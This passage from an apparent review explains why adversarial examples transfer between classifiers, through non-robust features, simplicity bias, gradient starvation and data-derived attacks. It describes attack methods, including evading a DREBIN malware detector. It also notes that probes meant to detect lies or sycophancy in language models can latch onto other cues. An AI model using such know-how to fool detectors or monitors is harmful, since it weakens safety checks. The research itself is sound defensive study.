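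Measurements on real networks also give reason not to assume much overlap. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compares classifiers by where in the input they are sensitive to attack. The similarity was near zero for any pair that included a network with standard training, and consistently positive between adversarially trained networks. The transfer of attacks between networks followed the same pattern. The attack was a basic one not designed to transfer, so the weak transfer between standard networks is again a lower bound on how well attacks can transfer between them.

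*Defense That Attacks* offers an explanation for the robust pairs. Maps of which pixels influenced each decision suggest that adversarially trained networks focus on the same meaningful parts of an object, while standard networks rely more on local textures and background. If so, networks can also share a weakness because they rely on the same robust features.

The kind of attack also affects how much shared data seems to matter. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026), transfer between two detectors depended more on a shared backbone (the main network in each detector) under one attack, and more on shared pretraining and training data under another. The researchers suggest that common data may lead different architectures to use overlapping non-robust cues, but their comparison doesn't identify the cues.

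### When every learner fits the data exactly

Learners A and B each ignore half of the weak features, which makes them somewhat less accurate. A learner that made the best possible use of the data would rely on all 100, so two such learners would rely on the same weak features. Ilyas and colleagues analysed a case of this kind, in which the vulnerability follows from the shape of the data.

In this setting, each class forms a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud of points, one centred at μ and the other at −μ. Both clouds have the same spread, described by a table of variances and covariances Σ. The learner uses maximum likelihood, which means it picks the centre and spread that make the data most probable. With unlimited data, it finds the true values. Apart from constants, its loss on an input is the squared distance from the centre of the input's class, with the squared distance in each direction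 divided by the variance in that direction.

The attacker adds δ to raise this loss but pays a penalty of C times the squared length of δ. (The theorem as printed has the plain length, but the proof uses the square.) Theorem 1 says that the attack raises the average loss by

tr[(I + (CΣ − I)⁻¹)²] − d

where d is the number of dimensions, I is the identity matrix and tr adds up the diagonal entries. C must be larger than 1 divided by the smallest variance, or the attacker could raise the loss without limit. When the directions vary independently, with variances σ₁ to σ_d, the formula becomes

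Σᵢ (1 + 1/(Cσᵢ − 1))² − d

The term in brackets is the factor by which the attacker stretches an input's offset from its class centre in direction i. For example, in two dimensions with C = 2 and a total variance of 2, if both variances are 1, the attacker doubles the offset in each direction, and the added loss is 4 + 4 − 2 = 6. If the variances are 1.4 and 0.6, the factors are about 1.56 and 6, and the added loss is about 2.4 + 36 − 2 = 36.4.

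The total variance is the same in both cases, but in the second the data's geometry differs from the attacker's. The attacker's constraint limits the length of a step equally in every direction. For steps of the same length, the learner's loss rises more along the narrow direction, because ordinary inputs vary little there. A small step in that direction therefore raises the loss a lot, which makes that direction the non-robust feature of this problem. For a fixed total variance, the added loss is smallest when all the variances are equal and the two geometries match. Adversarial training reduces the mismatch by making the learner assume more variance along the narrow direction than the data has.

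The formula depends only on the attacker's penalty and the data's variances, so any two learners that fit this data by maximum likelihood have the same weakness. But the theorem is about the likelihood loss, which doesn't directly determine the error rate. The class centres don't appear in the formula, so the same added loss could cause many errors if the clouds are close together and few if they are far apart. The theorem also assumes that every learner fits the same kind of model, so it can't by itself explain transfer from a network to a decision tree.

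### Why networks pick the same patterns

Real networks seldom use every pattern that predicts the label. If different networks rely on the same patterns, training must tend to favor those patterns over others. One proposed reason is simplicity bias, the tendency of training to find a simple solution when several would work.

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) defined a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to reach the best accuracy possible with that feature alone. A feature that is low for one class and high for the other needs one piece. If the classes alternate in five bands, the boundary needs four.

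The researchers built inputs with 50 features, one of the simple kind and 49 of the complex five-band kind, each sufficient alone to classify every input correctly. They then shuffled the values of chosen features among the inputs, so that those values no longer predicted the label. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the accuracy of fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks to chance, while shuffling all 49 complex features had no effect. The networks could learn the complex features, because they reached 100% accuracy with them when the researchers removed the simple one.

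The preference persisted even when it reduced accuracy. In another dataset, the simple feature allowed at most 95% accuracy, while each complex feature allowed 100%. Fully connected networks still used only the simple feature and scored about 95%.

Shah and colleagues repeated the test with images that each combined a handwritten digit with a photograph of a vehicle. One class paired the digit 0 with cars, and the other paired the digit 1 with trucks. MobileNetV2, GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 all relied on the digit and ignored the vehicle, although GoogLeNet could distinguish the vehicles with 95.4% accuracy when the vehicle was the only useful cue.

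This choice also gave the networks a shared weakness. The researchers computed a universal perturbation for each network, a fixed change that causes errors when added to many inputs. On the 50-feature data, the perturbations for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks were essentially the same, with 99.6% of the L2 budget used on the simple feature. Shah and colleagues' explanation is that "the notion of simplicity is consistent across models". Averaging the predictions of several independently trained networks didn't remove the weakness, since they all relied on the same feature.

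The digit in those pictures is easy to see, so the experiment most directly resembles learning a backdrop. But a faint pattern can be simple by the same measure. Each weak feature in the 100-feature example needs only one straight piece, and so does their average. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) uses "simplicity" differently, associating it with low-frequency features, which change gradually across an image. By that measure, a fine texture is not simple. In the paper's tests on CLIP models, adversarial robustness and accuracy on new kinds of data benefited from different amounts of simplicity bias. Evidence that networks are biased towards simple, visible cues therefore may not explain why they use faint ones.

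It is uncertain how extreme the bias is outside such constructed data. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out that earlier demonstrations used partly artificial datasets because nobody had a general definition of a feature. Their own account is rigorous but covers only networks with a single hidden layer. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) returns to the digit-and-vehicle pictures and reports a training method that gets networks to use the vehicle. Networks therefore ignore the vehicle because of how people usually train them.

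### How one pattern crowds out another

Gradient starvation is a more specific mechanism. Classifiers usually train with cross-entropy loss, which for two classes is log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the label times the network's score. An example's influence on the next training step is proportional to 1/(1 + e^m). This factor is 0.5 when m is 0, as it roughly is before training. Once a single feature has raised m to 5, the factor is 0.0067, about 75 times smaller. The network already classifies the example correctly with high confidence, so the example contributes little to learning its other features.

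The term "gradient starvation" comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which uses it to describe how frequent features slow the learning of rare ones. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives a general definition, in which one feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. The paper proves that this happens when two features differ in strength and the network's learning of one affects its learning of the other. The proof assumes two classes, two features and a very wide network that behaves almost linearly in its parameters.

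In the paper's demonstration, points from two classes lie on a plane. When a straight line can't separate the classes, a network with 500 hidden units learns a curved boundary that uses both coordinates. When the classes are moved slightly apart, so that a straight line can just separate them, the network uses only the horizontal coordinate. Its boundary then runs so close to the points that a small perturbation can push one across. The curved boundary does not return with longer training, a different optimiser, a different architecture or any of several standard remedies for overfitting.

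*Gradient Starvation* also tests the mechanism by interfering with it, using a method called spectral decoupling. The method penalizes large scores, which keeps one feature from raising an example's score so far that the others stop mattering. On CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy on perturbed images from 30.1% to 67.7%, while accuracy on ordinary images stayed at about 93%. Part of that gain may be illusory, because the attack that perturbs the images follows gradients, and a penalty on scores can make gradients less informative.

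Spectral decoupling also helped with a visible cue. The researchers trained a ResNet-50 to tell blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities, where blond men made up only 0.85% of the training set. With standard training, its accuracy was 94.61% on average but 40.35% on the group it handled worst. A version of spectral decoupling tuned separately for each class raised accuracy on the worst group to 83.24% and lowered the average to 91.64%. The same change to training helped in both cases, which is some evidence that visible and faint cues can gain influence in a similar way.

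The paper gives the example of a chess book that marks every best move with a red arrow. A network can predict the moves by finding the arrows. The book still contains all the information needed to learn chess, but once the network has found the arrows, learning chess would barely improve its predictions. Starvation can also be beneficial when the dominant feature is reliable, because ignoring weaker features protects the network from learning patterns that appear in the training data only by chance.

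These results explain why each network might use few features, but a shared weakness also requires two networks to use the same ones. In *Gradient Starvation*'s theory, a feature's strength depends on both the data and the untrained network. The same patterns could therefore differ in strength between two architectures, and training could starve different ones in each.

### What the learners contribute

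In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define a shortcut as a decision rule that works on test data of the same kind as the training data but fails on data that differs systematically from it. They think adversarial examples result at least partly from such rules.

Geirhos and colleagues trained a fully connected network to tell stars from moons in pictures where stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but did no better than random guessing when the positions changed. It had learned to use location instead of shape. They add that a convolutional network's design would prevent it from learning this shortcut from the same pictures.

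One account holds that four things determine which rule a network learns: its architecture, training data, loss and optimisation method. Networks with different architectures often share the other three, so an overlap in the rules they learn can't be credited to the data alone. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes another proposal, that networks already favour simple functions before training, when their weights are random.

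None of this explains the transfer from logistic regression to a decision tree that Papernot and colleagues measured on digits. A decision tree doesn't learn by following the gradient of cross-entropy, so gradient starvation can't have determined which pixels the tree used. The bound that Tsipras and colleagues proved does apply to trees, but only for data like theirs.

### Which of two cues a language model adopts

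The same ambiguity arises when developers adapt language models to a task. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes how the selection of training examples can make an unintended trait appear together with the intended one. The two traits are then "statistically indistinguishable" in the data, so nothing in the data directs training toward the intended one.

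Larger datasets don't solve this if they come from the same source. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) considers direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on pairs of responses with one marked as better. Citing Moya and colleagues, it gives two reasons why a model will rely on a spurious trait such as length. The better responses may have more of the trait on average, or the trait may correlate with real quality and so share its predictive value. Both are properties of the whole population of comparisons, so collecting more comparisons from it doesn't remove them.

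Recent experiments tested which of two equally predictive cues a model relies on. Researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, to separate Spanish code from English prose. They then tested it on English code and Spanish prose, and it sorted these by language. They repeated this with pairs drawn from 37 properties of text, training on both combinations of each pair, for 1,326 comparisons in all.

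The researchers summarised the results by giving each property a feature strength, a single number similar to a chess rating. The difference between two strengths predicts how far the model will lean towards one property when the two conflict. When the researchers left out a pair and predicted its result from the rest, they correctly identified which property the model favoured 92.4% of the time. Language and leetspeak (spelling with digits in place of letters) were among the strongest properties. Lying, harmfulness and sycophancy were among the weakest, so a classifier meant to detect lies could easily learn some other property that happened to accompany lies in its training set.

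The results are preliminary. An AI system carried out much of the work, and the lead researcher thinks it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong. A reader could notice most of the cues, and the experiments did not test adversarial examples.

Two classifiers built from the same language model and the same passages can rely on different cues, so a passage that misleads one need not mislead the other. Besides fine-tuning the model, the researchers trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read the model's internal activations and leave the model unchanged. Feature strengths predicted the probes' choices even better, at 96.5%, but the strengths for probes were only weakly correlated with those for fine-tuning. Naming the intended property in the prompt usually shifted the fine-tuned model towards that property but barely affected the probe.

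## Experiments that change the dataset and keep the training method

A researcher can test whether a classifier relies on a backdrop by photographing the same people in front of a different one. This doesn't work for a non-robust feature, because nobody knows what it looks like. Ilyas and colleagues instead used trained networks to rewrite the training images. They then trained new networks on the rewritten images in the standard way and tested them on unaltered photographs.

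They did this for CIFAR-10 and for a restricted version of ImageNet, which groups 203 of the original classes into nine broad ones such as dogs, birds and insects. In some of the new training sets, only a small perturbation connected an image with its label. In another, they tried to keep only robust features.

### Labels supported only by a small perturbation

The relabelled sets began with a ResNet-50 that had learned from the original images by standard training. For each image x, the researchers chose a target class t and searched for a nearby image x′ that the network would confidently assign to t:

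minimise L(x′, t) subject to ‖x′ − x‖₂ ≤ ε

Here L is the network's loss, and the search took 100 steps along the gradient of L. The new training set included x′ with the label t instead of its true label.

For CIFAR-10, ε was 0.5, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Each image has 3,072 colour values, so a perturbation of length 0.5 spread evenly across them changes each value by about 2.3 levels out of 255.

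The researchers chose the new label t in two ways. In the random set, they drew t at random for every image, so about a tenth of the CIFAR-10 images kept their true label by chance. In the fixed set, every class took the label of the next class in the list, so dogs were labeled "frog" and frogs were labeled "horse". Every label in the fixed set would look wrong to a person.

The table shows how often networks trained on each set were right about unaltered test images with their true labels.

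| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, fixed relabelling | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. On restricted ImageNet, a classifier that always answered "dog" would score 58% if each original class contributes the same number of test images, because 118 of the 203 original classes are dogs. But training on the relabelled sets doesn't favour that answer, because the fixed rule gives the dog photographs another label and random choice makes all nine labels about equally common.

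Ilyas and colleagues also tested the CIFAR-10 networks on CIFAR-10.1, a test set that other researchers collected later. The networks scored 55% after random relabelling and 44% after fixed relabelling. The patterns they had learned therefore generalized beyond the original test images.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment. With random labels they got 62.0% accuracy, very close to the original result. With fixed relabelling they got 33.4%, which is ten points below the original, perhaps because the training settings differed, but still more than three times the score for guessing.

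### Why images that look mislabelled can teach a correct classifier

For example, one image in the fixed set shows a dog, carries a perturbation that makes the ResNet-50 classify it as a frog, and is labeled "frog". A new network could learn this label from the visible dog or from the faint pattern in the perturbation, because both predict it well during training.

A network that learned from visible shapes and one that learned the faint pattern will give different answers on an unaltered photograph of a frog. The first will answer "horse", because frogs had that label in its training set. The second will answer "frog" if real frog photographs contain the same pattern. It is reasonable to expect that they do, because the original ResNet-50 learned from photographs of real frogs to treat the pattern as a sign of frogs.

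Ilyas and colleagues found that the new network gave the true class for 43.7% of the test images and the next class in the list for 16.2%. It had used the faint patterns more than the visible shapes, although it could have learned from either.

As a control, they rebuilt the fixed set using an adversarially trained network instead of the standard one. Such a network relies much less on non-robust features, so its perturbations should contain few of them. The network trained on this new set gave the true class for only 5.8% of the images and the next class for 65.5%. With no useful faint pattern to learn, it learned the wrong labels from the visible shapes.

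In the random set, images of dogs are split roughly equally among all ten labels, so the visible animal can't help a network predict the label. Most of what the network learns has to come from the perturbations.

The results would be different if perturbations only exploited faults in the ResNet-50. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) describes a classifier that gives a large weight to a quantity unrelated to the classes in natural images. An attacker can fool this classifier by slightly raising or lowering that quantity. A second classifier trained on the altered images would learn to use the same quantity and would do no better than chance on natural images.

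Another possibility is that the new network copies the old one. Eric Wallace raised this in the published discussion, with experiments in which networks learned from incorrectly labelled data. Engstrom and colleagues reply that the new network can't be copying the old one's weights, because the method also works when the two have different architectures. They agree that it copies features, which is their own explanation. Copied features would help the new network on natural images only if the old network's features were useful there.

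They add that visible cues can produce the same effect. Suppose a moderately accurate classifier associates green backgrounds with frogs and therefore labels a horse on grass "frog". A new classifier trained on such labels will also learn to associate green with frogs, and it will classify many real frogs correctly. Its success does not by itself show that it learned faint patterns. In the relabelled sets, the evidence for faint patterns is that the perturbations are small.

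### Robust features in the perturbations

A small perturbation might still contain a trace of something robust. Engstrom and colleagues give the example of a feature f that equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, which an attacker can change by at most 0.1. The feature is robust because a change that small can't reverse its sign.

Let the label y be 1 for "cat" and −1 for "dog", and assign it at random. Before the attack, y × f is 1 for half the images and −1 for the other half, so its average is 0 and f does not predict the label. The attacker then moves f by 0.1 towards each assigned label. Now y × f is 1.1 for half the images and −0.9 for the other half, so its average rises to 0.1. A classifier could learn from this slight correlation that high values of f mean "cat", and it would then classify ordinary cats correctly.

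*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) measured how much of this happened in the data. Goh took ten features from a robust linear classifier for CIFAR-10. Each is a weighted sum of pixel values, which let him prove that it met his criteria for robustness. He then trained a linear classifier on the relabelled sets using only those ten features. Its accuracy on ordinary test images was 23.5% after training on the random set and 6.81% after training on the fixed set.

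The first result shows that robust features leaked into the random set. Goh calls it a weak lower bound, because more complex robust features might leak more. He compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, but that total matches the restricted ImageNet result, and he tested on CIFAR-10. The 23.5% should be compared with 63.3%, which makes the leak a larger share of the total. Subtracting 23.5% from 63.3% doesn't give the accuracy due to non-robust features, since a classifier can get the same image right using either kind of feature.

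The control experiment also suggests a leak. Ilyas and colleagues built another random set with an adversarially trained network, whose perturbations should act mainly on robust features. Standard training on that set gave 25.2% accuracy.

Engstrom and colleagues accept the objection to the random set and say it was one reason they made the fixed one. In the fixed set, every cat is labeled "dog", so y × f starts at −1 and the attacker can raise it only to −0.9, which leaves the robust feature pointing to the wrong answer. This fits Goh's second result, which is below the 10% expected from guessing. He concludes that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the accuracy from training on the fixed set. The 43.7% is therefore better evidence for the data-based explanation than the higher 63.3% from the random set.

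### Five architectures and one source of attacks

The experiments so far show that ordinary photographs contain non-robust features that a network can learn. Transfer also requires different networks to learn the same features. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five architectures on the fixed set they had built with the ResNet-50 and measuring how accurately each classified ordinary test images. That accuracy indicates how well each architecture can learn the features that the ResNet-50 uses.

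They also used adversarial examples made against the ResNet-50 to attack networks with the same five architectures, trained on the original data. The examples most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from the fixed set. The researchers found the same relation with targeted attacks.

The data-based explanation predicts this agreement, and the prediction could have failed. If transfer had nothing to do with learnable features, we would not expect the two measurements to agree. But five points are very few. Two unrelated rankings of five items match exactly in one case out of 120, and they differ by at most one swap of neighbours in five cases out of 120, or about 4%. A correlation coefficient computed from five points has to exceed about 0.88 to be significant at the usual 5% level. Even if the observed correlation were 0.95, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere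 from about 0.4 to nearly 1.

Testing more architectures would narrow that range but would not identify the cause. Both measurements depend on the ResNet-50, so an architecture might score high on both because its design is similar. We also can't infer from the relation what share of transfer comes from non-robust features, or whether the relation would hold with a different source network.

Another kind of evidence comes from changing the perturbations. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) built a dataset from adversarial examples that don't transfer. Engstrom and colleagues report that this dataset also falls on the trend line, since networks learn little from it.

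Engstrom and colleagues acknowledge that some models may not learn the useful non-robust features in a dataset, and that perhaps only certain architectures can.

### Images rebuilt from a robust network's responses

If non-robust features in the data cause the vulnerability, removing them should produce robust networks without adversarial training. Ilyas and colleagues tested this with a "robustified" dataset. They began with an adversarially trained ResNet-50, whose last internal layer turns an image x into a list of numbers g(x). The network chooses a class from weighted sums of these numbers, which the researchers treated as its features.

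For each training image x, they picked a second training image at random. They then changed the pixels of the second image, over 1,000 gradient steps for CIFAR-10, to make the network respond to it as it did to x:

minimise ‖g(x_r) − g(x)‖₂ over the new image x_r

The change could be any size as long as every pixel stayed within its normal range. The finished image had the same label as x.

Because the starting image is random, anything left over from it is unrelated to the new label. The features that the robust network uses should predict the label about as well as before, and no other features should predict it. This depends on the optimisation leaving the other features unchanged, an assumption that the researchers state but could not enforce.

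They used the same method to make a control set from a network with standard training. The CIFAR-10 results below use perturbation budgets measured in the L2 norm.

| Training | Unaltered images | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original data | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original data | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Standard, robustified data | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
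| Standard, control data | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Standard training on the robustified images gave far more robustness than standard training on the originals, though much less than adversarial training. The control shows that rebuilding the images doesn't produce robustness by itself. Training other architectures on these sets gave the same results, so the images did not merely encode the first network's weights.

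Some of the shortfall came from the difference between rebuilt and natural images. Ilyas and colleagues made a version of the robustified data from noise instead of random photographs. A network trained on this version and tested at ε = 0.25 correctly classified 62.49% of unseen robustified images, but only 48.27% of ordinary test images.

Engstrom and colleagues concluded from the robustified data that none of the usual ingredients of training, such as the ResNet design or the optimiser, leads to adversarial vulnerability on every dataset. This follows if networks trained with all of those ingredients on the robustified data really are robust.

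### Non-robust features come back

Crawford and colleagues repeated this experiment with larger perturbations. They limited the perturbations in the maximum norm, where a limit of 8/255 allows every colour value to change by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

| Training | Unaltered images | ε = 3/255 | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original data | 94.1% | 3.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
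| Adversarial, original data | 87.8% | 83.2% | 61.6% | 14.2% |
| Standard, robustified data | 84.5% | 42.2% | 2.0% | 1.7% |

The robustified data made a large difference at 3/255 but almost none at 8/255, where the adversarially trained network still classified more than half of the images correctly. The same happened on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. At 8/255, a network trained on robustified data classified 12.7% of the images correctly, compared with 63.2% after adversarial training.

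These figures don't contradict those of 2019, because the budgets are different. For a CIFAR-10 image, a maximum-norm budget of 3/255 allows an L2 length of up to about 0.65, close to the larger budget of 0.5 that Ilyas and colleagues used. A budget of 8/255 allows up to about 1.74, more than three times that 0.5.

At 8/255, most successful perturbations also changed the answers of separately trained copies of the network, which suggests that they acted on features the copies shared. Crawford and colleagues had expected that the gap might instead arise because robustified data leaves networks exposed to adversarial bugs, which exploit a quirk of one trained model rather than a pattern in the data.

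The researchers therefore suspected that the network trained on the robustified data had gone back to using non-robust features. To check, they built a second-order dataset by repeating the rebuilding procedure with this network in place of the adversarially trained one. If the network relied on robust features, the new images should visibly resemble their labels, as the robustified images do. Instead, they mostly looked like the images that the optimisation started from, as in the control set.

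Crawford and colleagues conclude that non-robust features re-emerge when a network learns from robustified data by standard training. They visually compare sample images from the second-order dataset but do not report the accuracy of networks trained on it, which would have been stronger evidence. The collapse at 8/255 and the behaviour of the successful perturbations also support their conclusion.

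Their explanation is that robust features can contain useful non-robust ones. They draw on *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021), which extends the work of Ilyas and colleagues and argues that the two kinds of feature are entangled. For example, an adversarially trained network might recognise an ear by its whole outline. To reproduce the outline, the optimisation has to draw many fine edges, and a new network could learn to rely on a few of those edges while ignoring the overall shape. The new network would be easier to fool, even though the edges it uses are also part of the ear.

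If so, the assumption behind the robustified data fails, because nobody can keep the robust feature and remove its fragile parts. Crawford and colleagues argue that features depend on how a model processes the input as well as on the dataset. Li and colleagues had taken the gap as a sign that robust features are not enough to make a model robust. Crawford and colleagues therefore reject that view and argue that the network trained on robustified data no longer uses robust features.

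### Attacks that don't depend on the gradient

In *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?*, Tsilivis, Su and Kempe (2022) tried to design better training images, and their work also raised some doubt about how much robustness the earlier robustified data gave.

Their method uses kernel regression, which predicts the label of a new image from the labels of the training images, giving more influence to those that are similar. The prediction has an exact formula:

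f(x) = K(x, X)ᵀ K(X, X)⁻¹ Y

X and Y are the training images and labels, and K measures similarity. Tsilivis and colleagues chose a similarity measure that describes how neural networks learn when they are extremely wide. Because the formula contains the training images, they could calculate how changing a pixel in a training image would affect predictions on other images. They perturbed a batch of images to raise the classifier's error, adjusted the training images and labels to reduce that error, and repeated this with new batches.

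They then trained ordinary networks on the finished images and attacked them with projected gradient descent, a standard attack that repeatedly follows the gradient while staying within the budget. A small convolutional network for MNIST digits was still about 97% accurate, slightly better than the same network after adversarial training. Its accuracy fell to zero against AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks, some of which use no gradients, while the adversarially trained network still scored 88.77%.

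The cause was overconfidence. A high score for the right class shrinks the gradient that an attacker follows, by the same factor as in gradient starvation. When the score is 30, that factor is about 10⁻¹³, and rounding errors can hide the direction that the attack needs, so the attack can fail even on an image that is easy to misclassify. Researchers had previously seen this problem, called obfuscated gradients, mainly in defences that add randomness or non-smooth steps to a model, but here the training data alone produced it.

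Tsilivis and colleagues found the same problem with robustified data. They trained four architectures on the CIFAR-10 set that Ilyas and colleagues published and tested them with L2 budgets of almost exactly 0.5 and 0.25.

| Network | Unaltered images | Gradient attack, ε = 0.5 | AutoAttack, ε = 0.5 | AutoAttack, ε = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 65.25% | 63.73% | 0.47% | 10.42% |
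| AlexNet | 57.07% | 26.58% | 0.62% | 8.11% |
| VGG-11 | 68.41% | 47.49% | 6.94% | 26.33% |
| ResNet-20 | 72.36% | 35.71% | 0.19% | 7.21% |

Most of the apparent robustness disappeared, although VGG-11 kept some at the smaller budget. Ilyas and colleagues had reported 48.20% and 21.85% at these same budgets, so the larger perturbations in the 2026 repetition can't explain the difference.

The 2019 figures may be more reliable. Tsilivis and colleagues trained their own networks for up to 2,000 passes through the data and chose the learning rate that gave the best robust accuracy. If they measured that accuracy with the gradient attack, their choice would have favoured networks with uninformative gradients. Ilyas and colleagues also checked their ResNet-50 with up to 2,500 gradient steps, and with an attack based on the differences between raw class scores, which overconfidence affects much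 less. Accuracy levelled off at 48.27% under both. Their network may have been more robust than the later ones, but testing this would require an attack that doesn't use gradients. The 42.2% that Crawford and colleagues measured at 3/255 also comes from a gradient attack and needs the same test.

None of this affects the relabelled sets, because their results are accuracies on unaltered images and a stronger attack can't lower them. The evidence that photographs contain useful non-robust features is therefore much firmer than the evidence that editing the photographs can remove them.

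Engstrom and colleagues' counterexample is weaker than it first appeared, because networks trained in the standard way on robustified data remain vulnerable to larger perturbations or better attacks. Adversarial training, which changes how the network learns, still gave substantial robustness under AutoAttack in most of Tsilivis and colleagues' comparisons. They do not explain why using gradients to optimise a network's parameters against attacks works so much better than using them to optimise its training images.

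## Weaknesses found by analysing the dataset alone

Ilyas and colleagues used trained networks to find the patterns in their images, so the design of those networks may have influenced which patterns they found. In a more direct test, researchers design a perturbation using only statistics computed from the labelled data, then try it on trained models. If it fools several models, it can't have exploited a quirk of any one of them.

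If an attack designed from the dataset alone succeeds, that is good evidence that the models share a weakness to a pattern in the data. Failure is only weak evidence that they don't, because the statistics may have been too crude to find the pattern. The perturbations also have to be chosen before they are tested on a network, because researchers who try a thousand and report the ten that worked have used the network to choose them.

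### Moving inputs towards the other class's average

Tramèr and colleagues used a very simple statistic, the average of each class. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, let δ be half the difference between the average inputs:

δ = ½ (E[x | y = +1] − E[x | y = −1])

The attacker moves every input a distance ε along this line, towards the other class:

r = −ε · y · δ/‖δ‖

All inputs of one class get the same perturbation, whichever model the attacker is targeting. If no value may change by more than ε, the attacker keeps only the signs of the differences between the class averages and moves every value by ε. On the artificial data of Tsipras and colleagues, averaging in this way produces the shift of 0.6 that defeated every accurate classifier.

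For a linear classifier that makes few errors, a step about as long as δ is enough, on average, to bring an input's score to zero. The step is small when the two averages are close together, as they are in many image tasks.

Tramèr and colleagues extended the argument to other models by splitting a classifier into two stages. A mapping φ turns the input x into features, and a linear rule, w·φ(x) + b, turns the features into a score. In a neural network, φ is everything except the last layer. Their theorem holds under two conditions.

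One concerns the weights w, which must point at least partly along δ_φ, half the difference between the class averages of the features. The cosine of the angle between the two directions, written Δ, has to be much larger than the model's error rate. The other condition is that a step along δ in the input moves the features mostly along δ_φ. If the features move by α times δ_φ plus β times a sideways vector of the same length, the theorem requires

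average of −yα ≥ 1 + ((1 − Δ)/Δ) × average of |β|

When both conditions hold, the perturbed inputs fool the model with non-zero probability, which is a weak guarantee. For a linear classifier that works directly on pixels, β is zero and the second condition reduces to ε ≥ ‖δ‖.

The printed condition is somewhat too lenient. The proof assumes that the cosine between w and the sideways vector is at most 1 − Δ, but it can be as large as √(1 − Δ²). With Δ = 0.5 and an average |β| of 0.5, the average of −yα would have to reach about 1.87, not 1.5 as printed. The experimental results don't depend on this.

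In those experiments, Tramèr and colleagues trained four kinds of model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. They used the class averages to perturb the test images, with an L2 budget of 4.

| Model | Accuracy on ordinary digits | Accuracy after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% |

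Guessing would score about 50%, so three of the models had no useful accuracy after the shift. The convolutional network, which didn't meet the theorem's conditions, did better but still misclassified 24% of the images. Tramèr and colleagues also found that every linear or quadratic model whose weights did not align with the class averages was inaccurate. They concluded that all accurate linear and quadratic models for this task will share the weakness.

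The correct labels were still obvious to a person, but some of the images contained a faint "ghost" digit. This is expected because the average 7 minus the average 3 partly shows how the two shapes differ. An attack derived from data can work by weakening core features, so its success doesn't show that the models relied on anything spurious or too faint to see.

The method also worked on DREBIN, a collection of Android apps for training malware detectors. Tramèr and colleagues described each app by 1,000 yes-or-no features, and their models were more than 94% accurate. Changing fewer than ten features per app on average, in the direction of the class averages, reduced a linear model's accuracy to 65% and a neural network's to 72%. Changing ten features at random did not reduce accuracy.

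Computing class averages is a simple kind of learning. A classifier that assigns each input to the class with the nearer average is linear, and its weights point along δ, so the attack on 3s and 7s amounts to attacking that classifier and transferring the result. Analysing data therefore differs from using a surrogate model only in degree. Two averages depend much less on accidents of training than a network with millions of parameters does, but they are still biased towards patterns that a linear model can use.

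### Two digit classifiers with separate weaknesses

Tramèr and colleagues also tested a broader claim, that adversarial examples will transfer between any two models that are accurate and non-robust. The claim looked plausible on ordinary 3s and 7s, where a linear and a quadratic model were both more than 98% accurate, and over 60% of the adversarial examples made against one fooled the other.

The researchers then changed two pixels at the centre of each image so that they had opposite signs in every 3 and the same sign in every 7. A quadratic model can multiply the two values, and their product gives the label perfectly. A linear model can only add weighted pixel values. If both arrangements of signs are equally common within each class, each pixel averages zero in both classes, so a linear model learns nothing from these pixels and must still use the shapes of the digits.

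Both models remained easy to fool, but in different ways. An ordinary gradient attack fooled the linear model, and changing the signs of the centre pixels so that their product switched sign fooled the quadratic one. Neither perturbation worked on the other model, so the researchers had to combine them to fool both at once.

In this counterexample, the models had the same training images, and each model's weakness came from a predictive pattern in those images. But the models did not rely on the same pattern, contrary to the second step of the data-based explanation. Non-robust models therefore do not necessarily share weaknesses, even when the data is responsible for all of them. Defenders might be able to block transferred attacks on a model that is still vulnerable to direct ones.

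The altered images are artificial, and Tramèr and colleagues left open whether any real dataset behaves like them. Ordinary digits show a milder version of the effect. *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions* (2018) trained 50 neural networks on random samples of 10,000 MNIST images and compared adversarial examples made against networks with those made against support vector machines. Examples made against one network transferred to other networks, and the support vector machines were somewhat susceptible to them too. Examples made against support vector machines transferred less often to the networks, which fits the paper's theoretical result that they need not transfer. Papernot and colleagues had likewise found that, of their five models, the neural network was the hardest to fool with examples made against other models.

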